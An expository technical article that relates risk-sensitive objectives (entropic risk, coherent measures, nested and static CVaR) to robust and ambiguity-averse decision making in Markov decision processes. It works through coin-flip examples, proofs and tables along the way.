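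Jacobson showed that the best control over many steps is still linear in the state but depends on the covariance of the noise, so certainty equivalence fails. The same controllers solve deterministic games in which a risk-averse controller plays against an opponent and a risk-seeking one plays with a partner. Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, restate the adversarial game for a whole trajectory, with a quadratic penalty on the noise at every step. The game and the risk-sensitive problem have the same best controls but not the same value. Whittle (1981) extended Jacobson's work to controllers that have to estimate the state, and called the opponent the "phantom other".

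In the one-step example, the risk-averse cost is infinite for every u once θ reaches 1. The probability density of a large shock w falls like exp(−w²/2), while exp(θC) grows like exp(θw²/2). At θ = 1 the growth cancels the fall, and the average diverges. In the game, a large push w raises the cost by about w²/2 and carries a penalty of w²/(2θ). Above θ = 1 the gain exceeds the penalty, so the opponent pushes without limit. Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown" because the controller is so pessimistic that it rates every action as equally bad. In general the critical value is 1/(SΣ), where S is the weight on the final distance and Σ is the variance of the noise, so it is lower when final errors carry more weight or the noise is stronger.

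Breakdown requires unbounded losses. An MDP with finitely many steps and bounded rewards has a finite entropic risk for every θ, because the entropic risk cannot fall below the lowest possible return.

Stanford University's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* show the effect of θ below the critical value. In their example, disturbances travel along a chain of states, and the final state determines most of the loss.

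| θ | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 |
| 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.348 |

Raising θ from 0 to 1.25 noticeably reduced the spread of costs and only slightly increased their mean. Raising it further to 2 was a poor tradeoff between spread and mean, but it reduced the rare, very high costs that the objective weights most heavily at θ = 2.

### θ as distrust of a model

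Jacobson used the opponent to solve a problem with known noise. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent were interested in the opponent itself. Their *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001) considers a decision maker who has a best guess P about how the economy works but does not fully trust it. Other models are plausible to the extent that their relative entropy from P is small, and θ, as used here, measures the distrust. Hansen and Sargent's own θ is the reciprocal, because they multiply the relative entropy by it instead of dividing, so a high value means more trust.

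On this reading, θ should depend on the evidence. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2007) mentions a heuristic that Hansen and Sargent developed with Evan Anderson, based on "detection error probabilities". These measure how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the worst model with the nominal one. After three flips, the best test between a fair coin and the 1/4 coin is wrong about a third of the time, so the agent has some reason to fear the 1/4 coin. After 100 flips, the test is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, and θ = ln 3 would be too large. If θ reflected only a dislike of chance, the agent would have no reason to lower it as data accumulate.

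*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) connected the penalty to a fixed limit on relative entropy. The limit defines an ambiguity set, so the version with a limit is a form of maxmin expected utility. If the limit on the three-flip chain is 0.392, the relative entropy of three flips of the 1/4 coin, the adversary again chooses that coin, but the flips are now worth their mean of 0.75, without the extra 0.357 from the penalty. If the alternative to the flips is one guaranteed point, the agent with the limit takes the point and the agent with the penalty takes the flips, though both have the same worst model. The agent with the penalty is less cautious here because the penalty discounts a bad model for being implausible, while the limit treats all models within it alike.

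### Other penalties

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put both versions into one family. Variational preferences value an option f as

V(f) = min over models Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }

Here u represents the attitude to risk, and the penalty c represents the attitude to ambiguity. Different penalties give familiar rules:

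- If c is zero for P and infinite for every other model, the agent maximises expected utility under P.
- If c is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the agent follows maxmin expected utility.
- If c is KL(Q‖P)/θ, the agent has Hansen and Sargent's preferences.
- If c grows with the squared distance of the density ratio from 1, the agent subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, provided the returns do not vary too widely.

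The family needs a weaker axiom than Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, which the discounting example violates. In that example, mixing both options half and half with a payoff of zero changed the choice from 0.4 against a coin flip for 1 to 0.2 against a flip for 0.5, and the agent's preference reversed. The weaker axiom requires only that preferences stay the same when the constant payoff changes and the mixing proportions do not. A maxmin agent would have kept its preference, because halving every payoff halves the value it assigns to each option, and it has no penalty that stays the same size.

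Strzalecki proved that adding three of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle, to the variational axioms leaves relative entropy as the only possible penalty. Maccheroni and colleagues had thought of relative entropy as a convenient formula and doubted that any meaningful axiom would single it out. The entropic agent can plan backward without the reversals that affect maxmin agents because it obeys the sure-thing principle, which those reversals violate.

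A drawback is that the entropic agent does not make the usual choices on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Suppose its best guess gives each colour a chance of one third, and the adversary may change all three chances. The value of a bet still depends only on the best guess, by the identity, so the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.

### One parameter for two attitudes

Strzalecki uses the identity to raise a more basic objection. Suppose one agent trusts the fair coin but has the utility function −exp(−θx), and another is risk neutral but distrusts the coin to the degree θ. At θ = ln 3 both value the three flips at 1.107, and they assign the same value to every other policy in every undiscounted or discounted MDP with the same nominal model, so their choices in those problems can't show which agent is which.

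The two agents still need different advice. The distrustful agent has a reason to observe more flips before it commits, while the other already knows the odds. Strzalecki notes a similar problem in economics, where estimates of how much people would gain from removing model uncertainty depend on which interpretation the economist picks.

Bets whose odds both agents trust can distinguish them. In Ellsberg's two-urn example, suppose a red ball earns one point, Urn II is known to be half red, and both agents' best guess is that the unknown Urn I is also half red. The agent who dislikes chance values a bet on either urn at 0.369. The distrustful agent values the bet on Urn I at 0.369 but the bet on Urn II at its full mean of 0.5, because the adversary can't change the contents of a known urn. Strzalecki proposes measuring both attitudes this way, with the curvature of u estimated from choices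 about known lotteries and θ from the extra discount on unknown ones. To do this for an agent in an MDP, a designer has to say which transition probabilities are beyond doubt, and an ordinary nominal model does not contain that information.

Adding a probability distribution over models does not solve the problem if the agent applies the same θ to both chance and model uncertainty. Hau and colleagues studied agents who apply entropic risk to both, with a new model drawn at every step, and proved that this objective equals the ordinary entropic risk under the average model. For instance, if the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and is redrawn before each flip, the three flips are worth 1.107, the same as with a coin known to be fair. If the chance is drawn once for all three flips, the value drops to 1.004 because heads then tend to come together, which widens the spread of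 returns. The agent still evaluates a single distribution of returns, averaged over the two coins.

### Ambiguity and misspecification

Distrust itself can take two forms. A government choosing a climate policy may have several climate models and not know which is best, and it may also suspect that all of them are wrong. The first worry is ambiguity, and the second is misspecification. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give each its own place in the formula. They start from a set 𝒫 of "structured" models, which have some scientific or practical motivation. Every other probability distribution is an "unstructured" model that serves only to test how much an error could hurt. The version with relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent had proposed earlier, is

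V(f) = min over all models Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + (1/θ) · min over P in 𝒫 of KL(Q‖P) }

The size of 𝒫 reflects the ambiguity, and θ reflects the fear of misspecification. Because the order of the two minimisations does not matter, an agent can calculate the entropic value under each structured model and take the lowest. On the three-flip chain with linear utility, the combinations are:

| Structured models | No fear of misspecification | θ = ln 3 |
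|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | 1.5 | 1.107 |
| Chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.609 |

In the bottom right cell, the adversary starts from the 0.3 coin and lowers the chance of heads to 0.125, which is outside the structured set. The bottom left cell is the ordinary robust value. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a maxmin agent neutral towards misspecification because it takes the worst case over its own models but acts as though one of them must be right.

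They derive the rule from two rankings. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. When neither a sure payoff nor an uncertain one dominates the other, the agent takes the sure payoff. The three flips are worth between 0.609 and 1.717, depending on the structured coin, so neither they nor a sure payoff of one point dominates, and the agent takes the sure point.

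This separates ambiguity from misspecification, but the variational identity still applies to θ, so an agent with exponential utility who takes the worst case over the structured coins and has no fear of misspecification also arrives at 0.609. Distinguishing that agent from one who fears misspecification again requires lotteries with trusted odds, which the framework of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allows as possible consequences of a choice. They also take the set 𝒫 as given, reasoning that a policymaker knows which models are under consideration, so the theory does not help decide which models to include.

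*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) had already treated the two aversions separately for decisions over time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid the complications of time in their main example, an investment problem, by having the investor commit to a complete plan at the start. An agent that chooses again at every step cannot rely on that commitment, and if it has more than one structured model, it can face the same reversals as a maxmin agent.

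## 1999 to 2023: risk measured at every step equals a worst case at every step

Like exponential utility, a large class of risk measures, including CVaR, equals a worst case over models. For these measures, the adversary can choose any model in a fixed set without penalty. Researchers in finance found this for a single random payoff. An agent that acts over many steps can measure risk once, on the total return, or again at every step. Measuring it at every step gives exactly the equation used to solve the standard robust MDP.

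### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called any measure with all four "coherent". For a rule ρ that turns a random return into a number, where higher is better, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If Z is at least as high as Y in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≥ ρ(Y).
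- **Translation invariance.** Adding a sure amount m to every outcome raises ρ by m.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every outcome by a positive number c multiplies ρ by c.
- **Superadditivity.** ρ(Y + Z) ≥ ρ(Y) + ρ(Z), so holding two risks together is never worse than holding them apart. (For losses the inequality points the other way, and the name is subadditivity.)

CVaR has all four properties. Entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, since scaling a return changes the effective risk aversion. Value at risk lacks superadditivity. Suppose each of two independent loans returns 0 with probability 15 per cent and 1 otherwise. The 20 per cent quantile of each loan is 1, because the chance of default is below 20 per cent. The chance that at least one loan defaults is about 28 per cent, so the 20 per cent quantile of their total return is 1, whereas their separate quantiles add up to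 2. A bank using this measure would therefore value the pair at less than the two loans separately.

On a finite set of outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when some closed set 𝒬 of probability distributions satisfies

ρ(Z) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z]

Such a minimum is coherent. It is superadditive because an adversary must use one distribution for Y + Z, but can choose a different one for each return when Y and Z are evaluated separately. Conversely, every coherent measure ρ is such a minimum. To show this, let 𝒬 contain every distribution Q under which E_Q[Z] ≥ ρ(Z) for all returns Z. The minimum of E_Q[Z] over 𝒬 then can't fall below ρ(Z), and the separating hyperplane theorem supplies a Q in 𝒬 that reaches it. Artzner and colleagues described this as the universality of scenario-based methods. A firm that evaluates its position under several scenarios and keeps the worst result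 can reproduce any coherent measure, provided that a scenario can be a whole probability distribution.

The formula is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility with a linear utility function, but the set of distributions need not represent doubt about which distribution is correct. For CVaR, one trusted distribution P and the level α determine the set.

### The set behind CVaR

For CVaR, 𝒬 contains every distribution whose density ratio to P is at most 1/α:

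CVaR_α(Z) = min { E_Q[Z] : Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω }

The proof on a finite outcome space uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which (w − Z)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold w:

1. Take any Q in the set and any w. Since w − Z is never greater than (w − Z)⁺, E_Q[Z] ≥ w − E_Q[(w − Z)⁺].
2. The shortfall is never negative and Q is at most P/α, so E_Q[(w − Z)⁺] ≤ E_P[(w − Z)⁺]/α. Therefore E_Q[Z] ≥ w − E_P[(w − Z)⁺]/α.
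3. This holds for every w, including the one that makes the right side largest. At that w the right side is the CVaR, so no Q in the set can push the mean below it.
4. To reach the CVaR, sort the outcomes from worst to best and raise each probability to its cap, P(ω)/α, until the total is 1. The last outcome to receive any probability gets only what is left. This Q covers exactly the worst share α of P, so its mean is the CVaR.

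On the three-flip chain with α = 1/2, the adversary can at most double the probability of each sequence. It raises the sequence without heads and the three with one head from 1/8 to 1/4 each, so the other four get probability zero. The mean is 0.75, as before. The entropic adversary left every sequence possible and only made the good ones less likely.

### Rectangular robust MDPs

The corresponding step for robust MDPs was to find sets of models for which an agent could plan one step at a time. According to Ou and Bi, researchers had studied MDPs with imprecisely known transition probabilities since the 1970s, mostly by placing linear bounds on the probabilities. Those methods were slow and often produced overly cautious policies. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), which first circulated as a technical report, and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition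 Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) gave the field its modern form. Both reached journals in 2005.

Both rely on rectangularity. An ambiguity set is rectangular if it consists of a separate set 𝒫(s, a) of next-state distributions for each state-action pair, and the adversary can choose from each of these sets independently.

Requiring a rectangular set can lower the worst-case mean. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent earns one point for heads on the first flip and one point for tails on the second. If both flips use the same coin, with chance p of heads, the mean return is p + (1 − p) = 1 whatever p is. A rectangular set gives each flip its own chance of heads, so the adversary picks 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second, and the mean falls to 0.6. Rectangularity makes no difference on the three-flip chain, because the adversary wants few heads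 on every flip and chooses 0.3 each time.

In return, rectangularity gives a robust version of the Bellman equation, the recursion that solves an ordinary MDP by expressing the value of each state through the values of its successors:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) }

(If the reward depends on the next state, it moves inside the sum.) The equation is correct because lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of an earlier one. The adversary can therefore choose the worst case at every state-action pair at once, and the agent can work backward from the last step. Iyengar proved that all the main results of dynamic programming hold in this setting, for both finite and infinite horizons.

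The extra minimisation need not add much computation. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003), an earlier conference paper, limits the relative entropy between each admissible distribution and the estimate. Its algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

Without rectangularity, the worst choice at one state may rule out the worst choice at another, so the adversary has to weigh them against each other. Ou and Bi credit Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with proving that the general problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for solving it is unlikely to exist. Ou and Bi add their own proof, which encodes a logical satisfiability problem as a robust MDP.

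A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the adversary's choices separate between states but allows its choices for different actions within a state to be linked. Ou and Bi explain that under the stronger condition the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing a distribution, while under s-rectangularity it has to commit beforehand. Suppose the adversary hides a prize worth one point behind one of two doors. If it sees the agent's choice first, the agent gets nothing, but if it has to commit first, the agent can choose a door at random and win half a point on average. The weaker condition generally leads to less cautious policies, and the example shows why the best policy may need to randomise.

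### The same equation from the risk side

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruszczyński, 2009) introduced the Markov risk measure. At every step, the agent applies a risk measure to the value of the next state and adds the immediate reward. This is nested risk, whereas under static risk the agent applies the measure once, to the total return. Ruszczyński derived the Bellman equations for finite and discounted infinite horizons, and developed a policy iteration method for the infinite horizon and proved that it converges.

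With CVaR as the risk measure, the two Bellman equations are:

| Objective | V(s) equals the maximum over actions a of |
|---|---|
| Robust, rectangular set | r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) |
| Nested CVaR | r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α of V(s′), with s′ drawn from P(s, a, ·) |

The dual form of CVaR turns the second line into the first. The set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution p with p(s′) ≤ P(s, a, s′)/α for all next states s′. Over a finite horizon, the two recursions start from the same final values, so they agree at every earlier step. Over an infinite horizon with γ below 1, the equation has only one solution. In both cases, the two agents therefore assign the same value to every state and have the same optimal actions. Replacing CVaR with another coherent risk measure changes only the set 𝒫(s, a).

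The robust agent that allowed a chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 is an example of this equivalence. Raising the chance of tails from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a density ratio of 1.4, so the agent's set for one flip is exactly the CVaR set at α = 1/1.4 = 5/7. An agent that is certain the coin is fair and applies CVaR at 5/7 to every flip also values the chain at 0.9.

Any rectangular set defines a coherent measure at each state-action pair, because a minimum of means is always coherent. That measure need not depend only on the nominal distribution of returns. If the set allows more error in the probability of one transition than in that of another with the same nominal probability, the robust agent will value gambles with the same nominal odds differently, as people do with Ellsberg's two urns, while an agent that applies CVaR at one fixed level will always value them equally.

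### Osogami's three theorems

In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, Osogami (2012) stated the connection for reinforcement learning, where robust and risk-sensitive MDPs had developed independently. He calls two problems equivalent if they share a state space and have the same optimal action in every state, whatever the MDP's parameter values. He expected research on each kind of MDP to help the other. Recursively defined risk measures are hard to interpret, and the equivalent robust problem makes their meaning plain. Robust policies were often too cautious or too hard to compute, and risk-sensitive methods might suggest better uncertainty sets.

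His first theorem covers rewards determined by the state and action. Maximising nested CVaR is then equivalent to solving the robust MDP in which no transition probability exceeds 1/α times its nominal value. The second theorem allows random rewards whose distribution is also uncertain. The agent takes the CVaR of each immediate reward and of the next state's value, and the adversary may distort both distributions subject to the same cap.

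The third theorem replaces the single number α with a curve. Osogami objected that one number gives the designer too little control, since the adversary gives the best outcomes no probability when α is small and can hardly raise the probability of the worst ones when α is near 1. His more general set lets the adversary give the worst share t of outcomes a total probability of at most g(t), where g is a concave curve that rises from 0 to 1. Plain CVaR corresponds to g(t) = min(t/α, 1), and the other curves correspond to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

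For example, let the risk measure be half the mean plus half the CVaR at 1/2. One fair flip is then worth half of 0.5 plus half of 0, or 0.25. The curve gives g(1/2) = 3/4, so the adversary can raise the probability of tails to 3/4 but no higher. Applying this measure at every flip gives the chain a value of 0.75. Osogami also proved the corresponding result for exponential utility, where a relative-entropy penalty at each step replaces the cap.

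### General state spaces

These results assumed finitely many states, but a stock level or a bank balance can vary continuously, and losses may have no upper limit. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) covers these cases. In its model, the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance. In a warehouse, for example, next week's stock is this week's stock plus deliveries minus demand, and only the demand is random. The adversary changes the distribution of the disturbance but not the function.

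The main difficulty is technical and comes from having infinitely many outcomes. A coherent measure then needs a continuity condition, the Fatou property, to equal a worst case over distributions, and the worst distribution has to vary with the state in a way that keeps all the averages well defined. Under conditions that ensure this, Bäuerle and Glauner proved that the Bellman equation holds and that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. With an infinite horizon and a coherent measure, the policy can also be stationary. If the costs are bounded, the measure need not be coherent, as long as it is monotone and translation invariant, has the Fatou property, and assigns zero to a return of zero.

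They also showed that the nested value equals a single worst-case mean of the total discounted cost, taken over every way the adversary can pick a distribution at each step, which gives the recursive definition an interpretation for the whole episode. The set of possible distributions over episodes generally depends on the agent's policy, because the policy determines which states and actions arise. In some problems with a one-dimensional state, such as those where a higher state is always worse and the agent averages CVaRs at various levels, the same set applies to every policy. The nested objective is then a coherent risk measure of the total cost, though an unfamiliar one.

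The companion paper *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) starts from the robust problem and adds a special case. If a larger disturbance always leads to a worse state, the adversary has one best distribution for each disturbance and uses it in every state. The agent can then solve an ordinary MDP with those distorted probabilities. The three-flip chain is an example, because tails are always bad for the agent. The paper also proves that neither player needs to randomise, unlike in most two-player games. However, a counterexample shows that the value can change if the adversary has to move first.

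### Soft robust MDPs

In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang and colleagues extended the equivalence to convex risk measures. These keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two properties with a weaker one. For returns, a mixture of two payoffs must be worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values. Entropic risk qualifies, although it is not coherent. Every convex measure equals a worst case with a penalty D on the distance from the nominal distribution, as in the variational preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues. The Bellman equation becomes

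V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p of [ Σ p(s′)V(s′) + D(p, P(s, a)) ] }

The robust problem behind this equation is called a "soft robust" MDP because a penalty replaces the hard boundary of the ambiguity set. The ordinary robust MDP is again the special case in which the penalty is either zero or infinite. A penalty equal to relative entropy divided by θ gives entropic risk at every step. Zhang and colleagues proved that the risk-sensitive and soft robust problems have the same values, both for the best policy and for any fixed stationary policy.

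The result for fixed policies required a change to Ruszczyński's definition. Suppose an agent randomises evenly between moving to a state worth 0 and moving to one worth 1, and measures risk by CVaR at 1/2. Ruszczyński's measure treats the agent's random choice of action as part of the risk, so the value is 0. Zhang and colleagues take an ordinary average over the agent's actions and apply the risk measure only to the environment, which gives 0.5. The adversary can then change the environment but not the agent's action probabilities. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. They also give the same optimal value for many risk measures, but can differ if the best policy under Ruszczyński's definition has to randomise.

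The change helps policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises the value. Under Ruszczyński's definition, these methods can stop at a suboptimal policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that under their own definition they approach the best value, provided that every policy sometimes visits every state in its worst-case model. The proof assumes exact gradients, which are hard to obtain in practice because the gradient is an average over episodes in the worst-case model and the agent only has data from the nominal model.

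For learning from a fixed data set, they used the entropic case instead. Its Bellman equation contains the logarithm of an average, and a few samples give a poor estimate of that. Their algorithm, robust fitted-Z iteration, learns the average inside the logarithm, which ordinary regression can estimate, and takes the logarithm afterward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a function class F that can represent the answer, and an allowed error ε, the number of samples that suffices is of the order of

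C² · (exp(θ/(1 − γ))/θ)² · log|F| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

Here C measures how poorly the data cover the situations the agent could meet under a changed model. The comparable bound for a risk-neutral agent has C instead of C² and lacks the factor containing the exponential. That factor is smallest when θ = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, raising θ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the bound by about 650,000.

As θ approaches 0, the bound goes to infinity even though the problem approaches the ordinary one, so the bound must be too pessimistic for small θ. For large θ, Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the exponential is inherent to the problem or comes only from their proof, but they point to results in similar settings that suggest it is unavoidable. An earlier algorithm, for an ambiguity set with a hard boundary, has no exponential in its bound, but it has to learn an additional function and its bound depends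 more strongly on 1/(1 − γ).

### How cautious nested risk is

On the three-flip chain, CVaR at 1/2 of a single flip is 0, because tails make up the worst half. Applying CVaR backward from the last flip therefore gives the whole chain a value of 0. In robust terms, the adversary may double the probability of tails at every flip, which makes tails certain. This raises the probability of three tails from 1/8 to 1, a density ratio of 8. CVaR at 1/2 of the total return limits this ratio to 2 for the whole sequence, which gives a value of 0.75. Over T steps, a cap of 1/α per step allows a ratio of up to (1/α)^T.

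The gap widens with the length of the episode:

| Flips | α | Mean | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 100 | 3/4 | 50 | 47.9 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 50 | 46.0 | 0 |

Good and bad luck largely cancel over 100 independent flips, so the gap between the mean and the CVaR of the total grows only with the square root of the number of flips. Nested CVaR subtracts the same amount for every flip, so its gap grows in proportion to that number. At α = 1/2, an agent maximizing nested CVaR prefers one guaranteed point to 100 flips, although the chance that the flips earn one point or less is about 1 in 10²⁸. Such excessive caution is the usual complaint about nested risk and rectangular robust MDPs, and the complaint is justified for long episodes with a fixed α.

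A designer can choose a milder level. At level 2/3, the nested CVaR of the three flips is 0.75, which equals the CVaR of their total at level 1/2. But the level that gives this match depends on the length of the episode, and for 100 flips it is about 0.93. One of Osogami's curves would need a similar adjustment.

Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose an episode has a 40 per cent chance of entering a branch that always returns 0. Otherwise it enters a branch that returns 0 one time in six and 3 the rest of the time. Half of all episodes return 0, so the CVaR at 1/2 of the total return is 0. The nested calculation gives 2 for the better branch and 0.4 at the start. The adversary in the nested calculation can at most double a probability at each step. To match the static result, it would have to make the return of 0 certain in the better branch, which is six times its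 nominal probability.

### Time consistency

The main argument for nested risk is that the agent has no reason to abandon its own plan. To see how static CVaR differs, suppose that before the third flip the agent may take 0.4 points instead of flipping. For CVaR at 1/2 of the total return, the best plan depends on the first two flips:

| First two flips | Best plan for CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
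|---|---|---|
| No heads | flip | take 0.4 |
| One head | take 0.4 | take 0.4 |
| Two heads | either | take 0.4 |

After two tails, every possible total is in the worst half, so only the average matters, and a flip's average of 0.5 beats 0.4. The plan has a CVaR of 0.95. But an agent that reaches two tails and applies CVaR at 1/2 to what remains values the flip at 0 and takes the 0.4. This lowers the CVaR of its total return, measured from the start, to 0.9.

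An agent can avoid the reversal by keeping to its original plan, but then it has to remember its earlier rewards, even though they don't affect what can happen next. *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011), which calls CVaR average value-at-risk, shows that the static problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with an extended state. The nested agent doesn't have to remember its earlier rewards. It takes the 0.4 in every case, both in advance and when the time comes. Bäuerle and Glauner cite a proof that risk measures are time-consistent exactly when they apply a static measure again at each step. The mean and undiscounted entropic risk qualify because of the tower property.

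Nested risk thus keeps both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, which Siniscalchi showed to be in tension. But its ambiguity set must be rectangular, so it has to include models in which the worst happens at every step, even if the designer thinks no such model is plausible.

A policy with a low nested value can still be good. In the example with the optional 0.4, the nested agent values its position at only 0.4, but the CVaR of its total return is 0.9, close to the best possible 0.95. Nesting does more harm when a sure payoff can replace many steps at once, such as one point instead of 100 flips.

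## 2015: the CVaR of the total return equals a worst case with a limited budget

Under nested risk, the adversary can distort every step as strongly as if it were the only one. In 2015, Chow and colleagues instead gave the adversary a single budget for the whole episode. The CVaR of the total return equals the lowest mean return this adversary can force. An agent that maximises static CVaR is therefore also robust, but its ambiguity set limits the total distortion over the episode, so it is not rectangular.

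### The proposition and its proof

At each step, the adversary multiplies the transition probability P(s, a, s′) of each possible next state by a nonnegative factor δ(s′). The new probabilities must still add up to one, so the factors average 1 under the nominal model. Let D be the product of the factors along one trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. The adversary may choose any factors that keep D at or below 1/α on every trajectory.

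Chow and colleagues state their Proposition 1 for costs. For returns and a fixed policy, it reads:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over admissible factors of E[Z under the changed probabilities]

This resembles the dual form of CVaR, in which the adversary can pick any distribution whose density ratio to the nominal one is at most 1/α. There, the adversary reweights finished episodes, whereas here it must act during the episode and can change only the environment's transitions.

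The following proof assumes finitely many steps and a deterministic policy.

1. The nominal probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities. Multiplying each of them by its factor multiplies the probability of the trajectory by D.
2. The mean return under the adversary is therefore the sum of P·D·Z over all trajectories.
3. D is never negative and never above 1/α, and the new probabilities add up to one. These are exactly the conditions in the dual form, so the mean cannot fall below the CVaR.
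4. To show that the adversary can reach the CVaR, take the worst distribution Q from the dual form and set D = Q/P for each trajectory. For each partial history h, let M(h) be the nominal average of D over all the ways in which the episode can continue. M is 1 at the start of the episode and equals D at the end.
5. When the history grows from h to h′, let the adversary use the factor M(h′)/M(h). These factors average 1, because M(h) is the average of the possible values of M(h′). Their product along a trajectory is D, because all the intermediate values cancel. (If M(h) is zero, the adversary has already ruled h out, and it can leave later transitions alone.)
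6. The adversary has now produced Q one step at a time, so the mean return equals the CVaR.

Chow and colleagues give a shorter proof. After the first three steps, they replace the product of factors with an arbitrary weight on each trajectory, without constructing factors that produce it. Steps 4 and 5 are needed to construct these factors, which can depend on the entire history.

The policy has to be deterministic because the adversary can't change the agent's random choices. If the agent randomises evenly between a sure 0 and a sure 1, as in the earlier example, the mean stays at 0.5 whatever the adversary does, but the CVaR at 1/2 is 0. Godbout and Durand restrict their analysis to deterministic policies in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) to keep the agent's randomness separate from the environment's. The published version of the 2015 paper allows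 randomised policies, for which the equality can fail.

### How the budget limits the damage

On the three-flip chain at α = 1/2, the budget is 2. Making tails certain on one flip uses it up, whereas the nested adversary could make tails certain on all three.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the adversary uses up the budget step by step. A budget of 2 allows one doubling, and a budget of 8 allows three. At α = 1/8 the adversary can therefore make every flip tails, and the CVaR is 0. As a conference reviewer pointed out, the paper's statement that the worst cannot happen at every step is true only when the budget is small relative to the length of the episode.

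The same reviewer asked why a cap on increases in probability should limit the adversary at all, since the adversary could do as much harm by setting the probability of good transitions to zero. Chow and colleagues replied that the probabilities have to add up to one, so a cap on increases also limits decreases. If the adversary removes some trajectories, it has to scale up the rest, by at most 1/α, so the trajectories it removes can have a total nominal probability of at most 1 − α. That limit is 50 per cent at α = 1/2 and 89 per cent at α = 0.11. At α = 1 the adversary can't change anything.

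### The worst case for three flips

As in the dual form, the adversary at α = 1/2 doubles the probability of each of the four sequences with at most one head and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Three of these four sequences begin with tails, so the first flip is tails with probability 3/4. The probabilities for later flips are found by the same counting. The last column shows the budget left before each flip, which is 2 divided by the product of the factors used so far.

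| Flips so far | Chance of tails next | Factor on tails | Factor on heads | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Tails | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two heads in a row never occur. After two tails, the adversary has used its whole budget (3/2 × 4/3 = 2), so the third flip must stay fair. After one head and one tail in either order, the third flip must be tails, because another head would bring the total to two. The mean number of heads is again 0.75.

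The budget can grow as well as shrink. It grows whenever the adversary makes an event less likely and the event happens anyway (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021, *ACReL*). On the chain, the adversary halves the chance of a head on the first flip. If a head comes up anyway, the budget rises from 2 to 4. The adversary can't exploit this to gain budget at will, because lowering the probability of one next state means raising that of another, and the budget shrinks if the other one occurs.

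### The adversary needs a memory

In this worst case, the third flip is fair after tails-tails but certain to be tails after heads-tails. An adversary that sees only the last flip cannot produce this distribution, because both histories end in tails and it has to treat them alike. No other admissible distribution has a mean as low as 0.75, since the four low sequences are already at their cap and moving probability to the others would add heads. This adversary therefore cannot lower the mean to 0.75.

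This matters because Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the step number, the current state and action, and the next state. In the three-flip chain, a state that records the last result is enough to determine the reward. With that state, the worst mean under the paper's own constraint is higher than the CVaR:

| What the adversary knows before each flip | Lowest mean return it can force |
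|---|---|
| Which flip it is | 1 |
| Which flip it is, and the last result | 0.875 |
| All earlier results | 0.75 |

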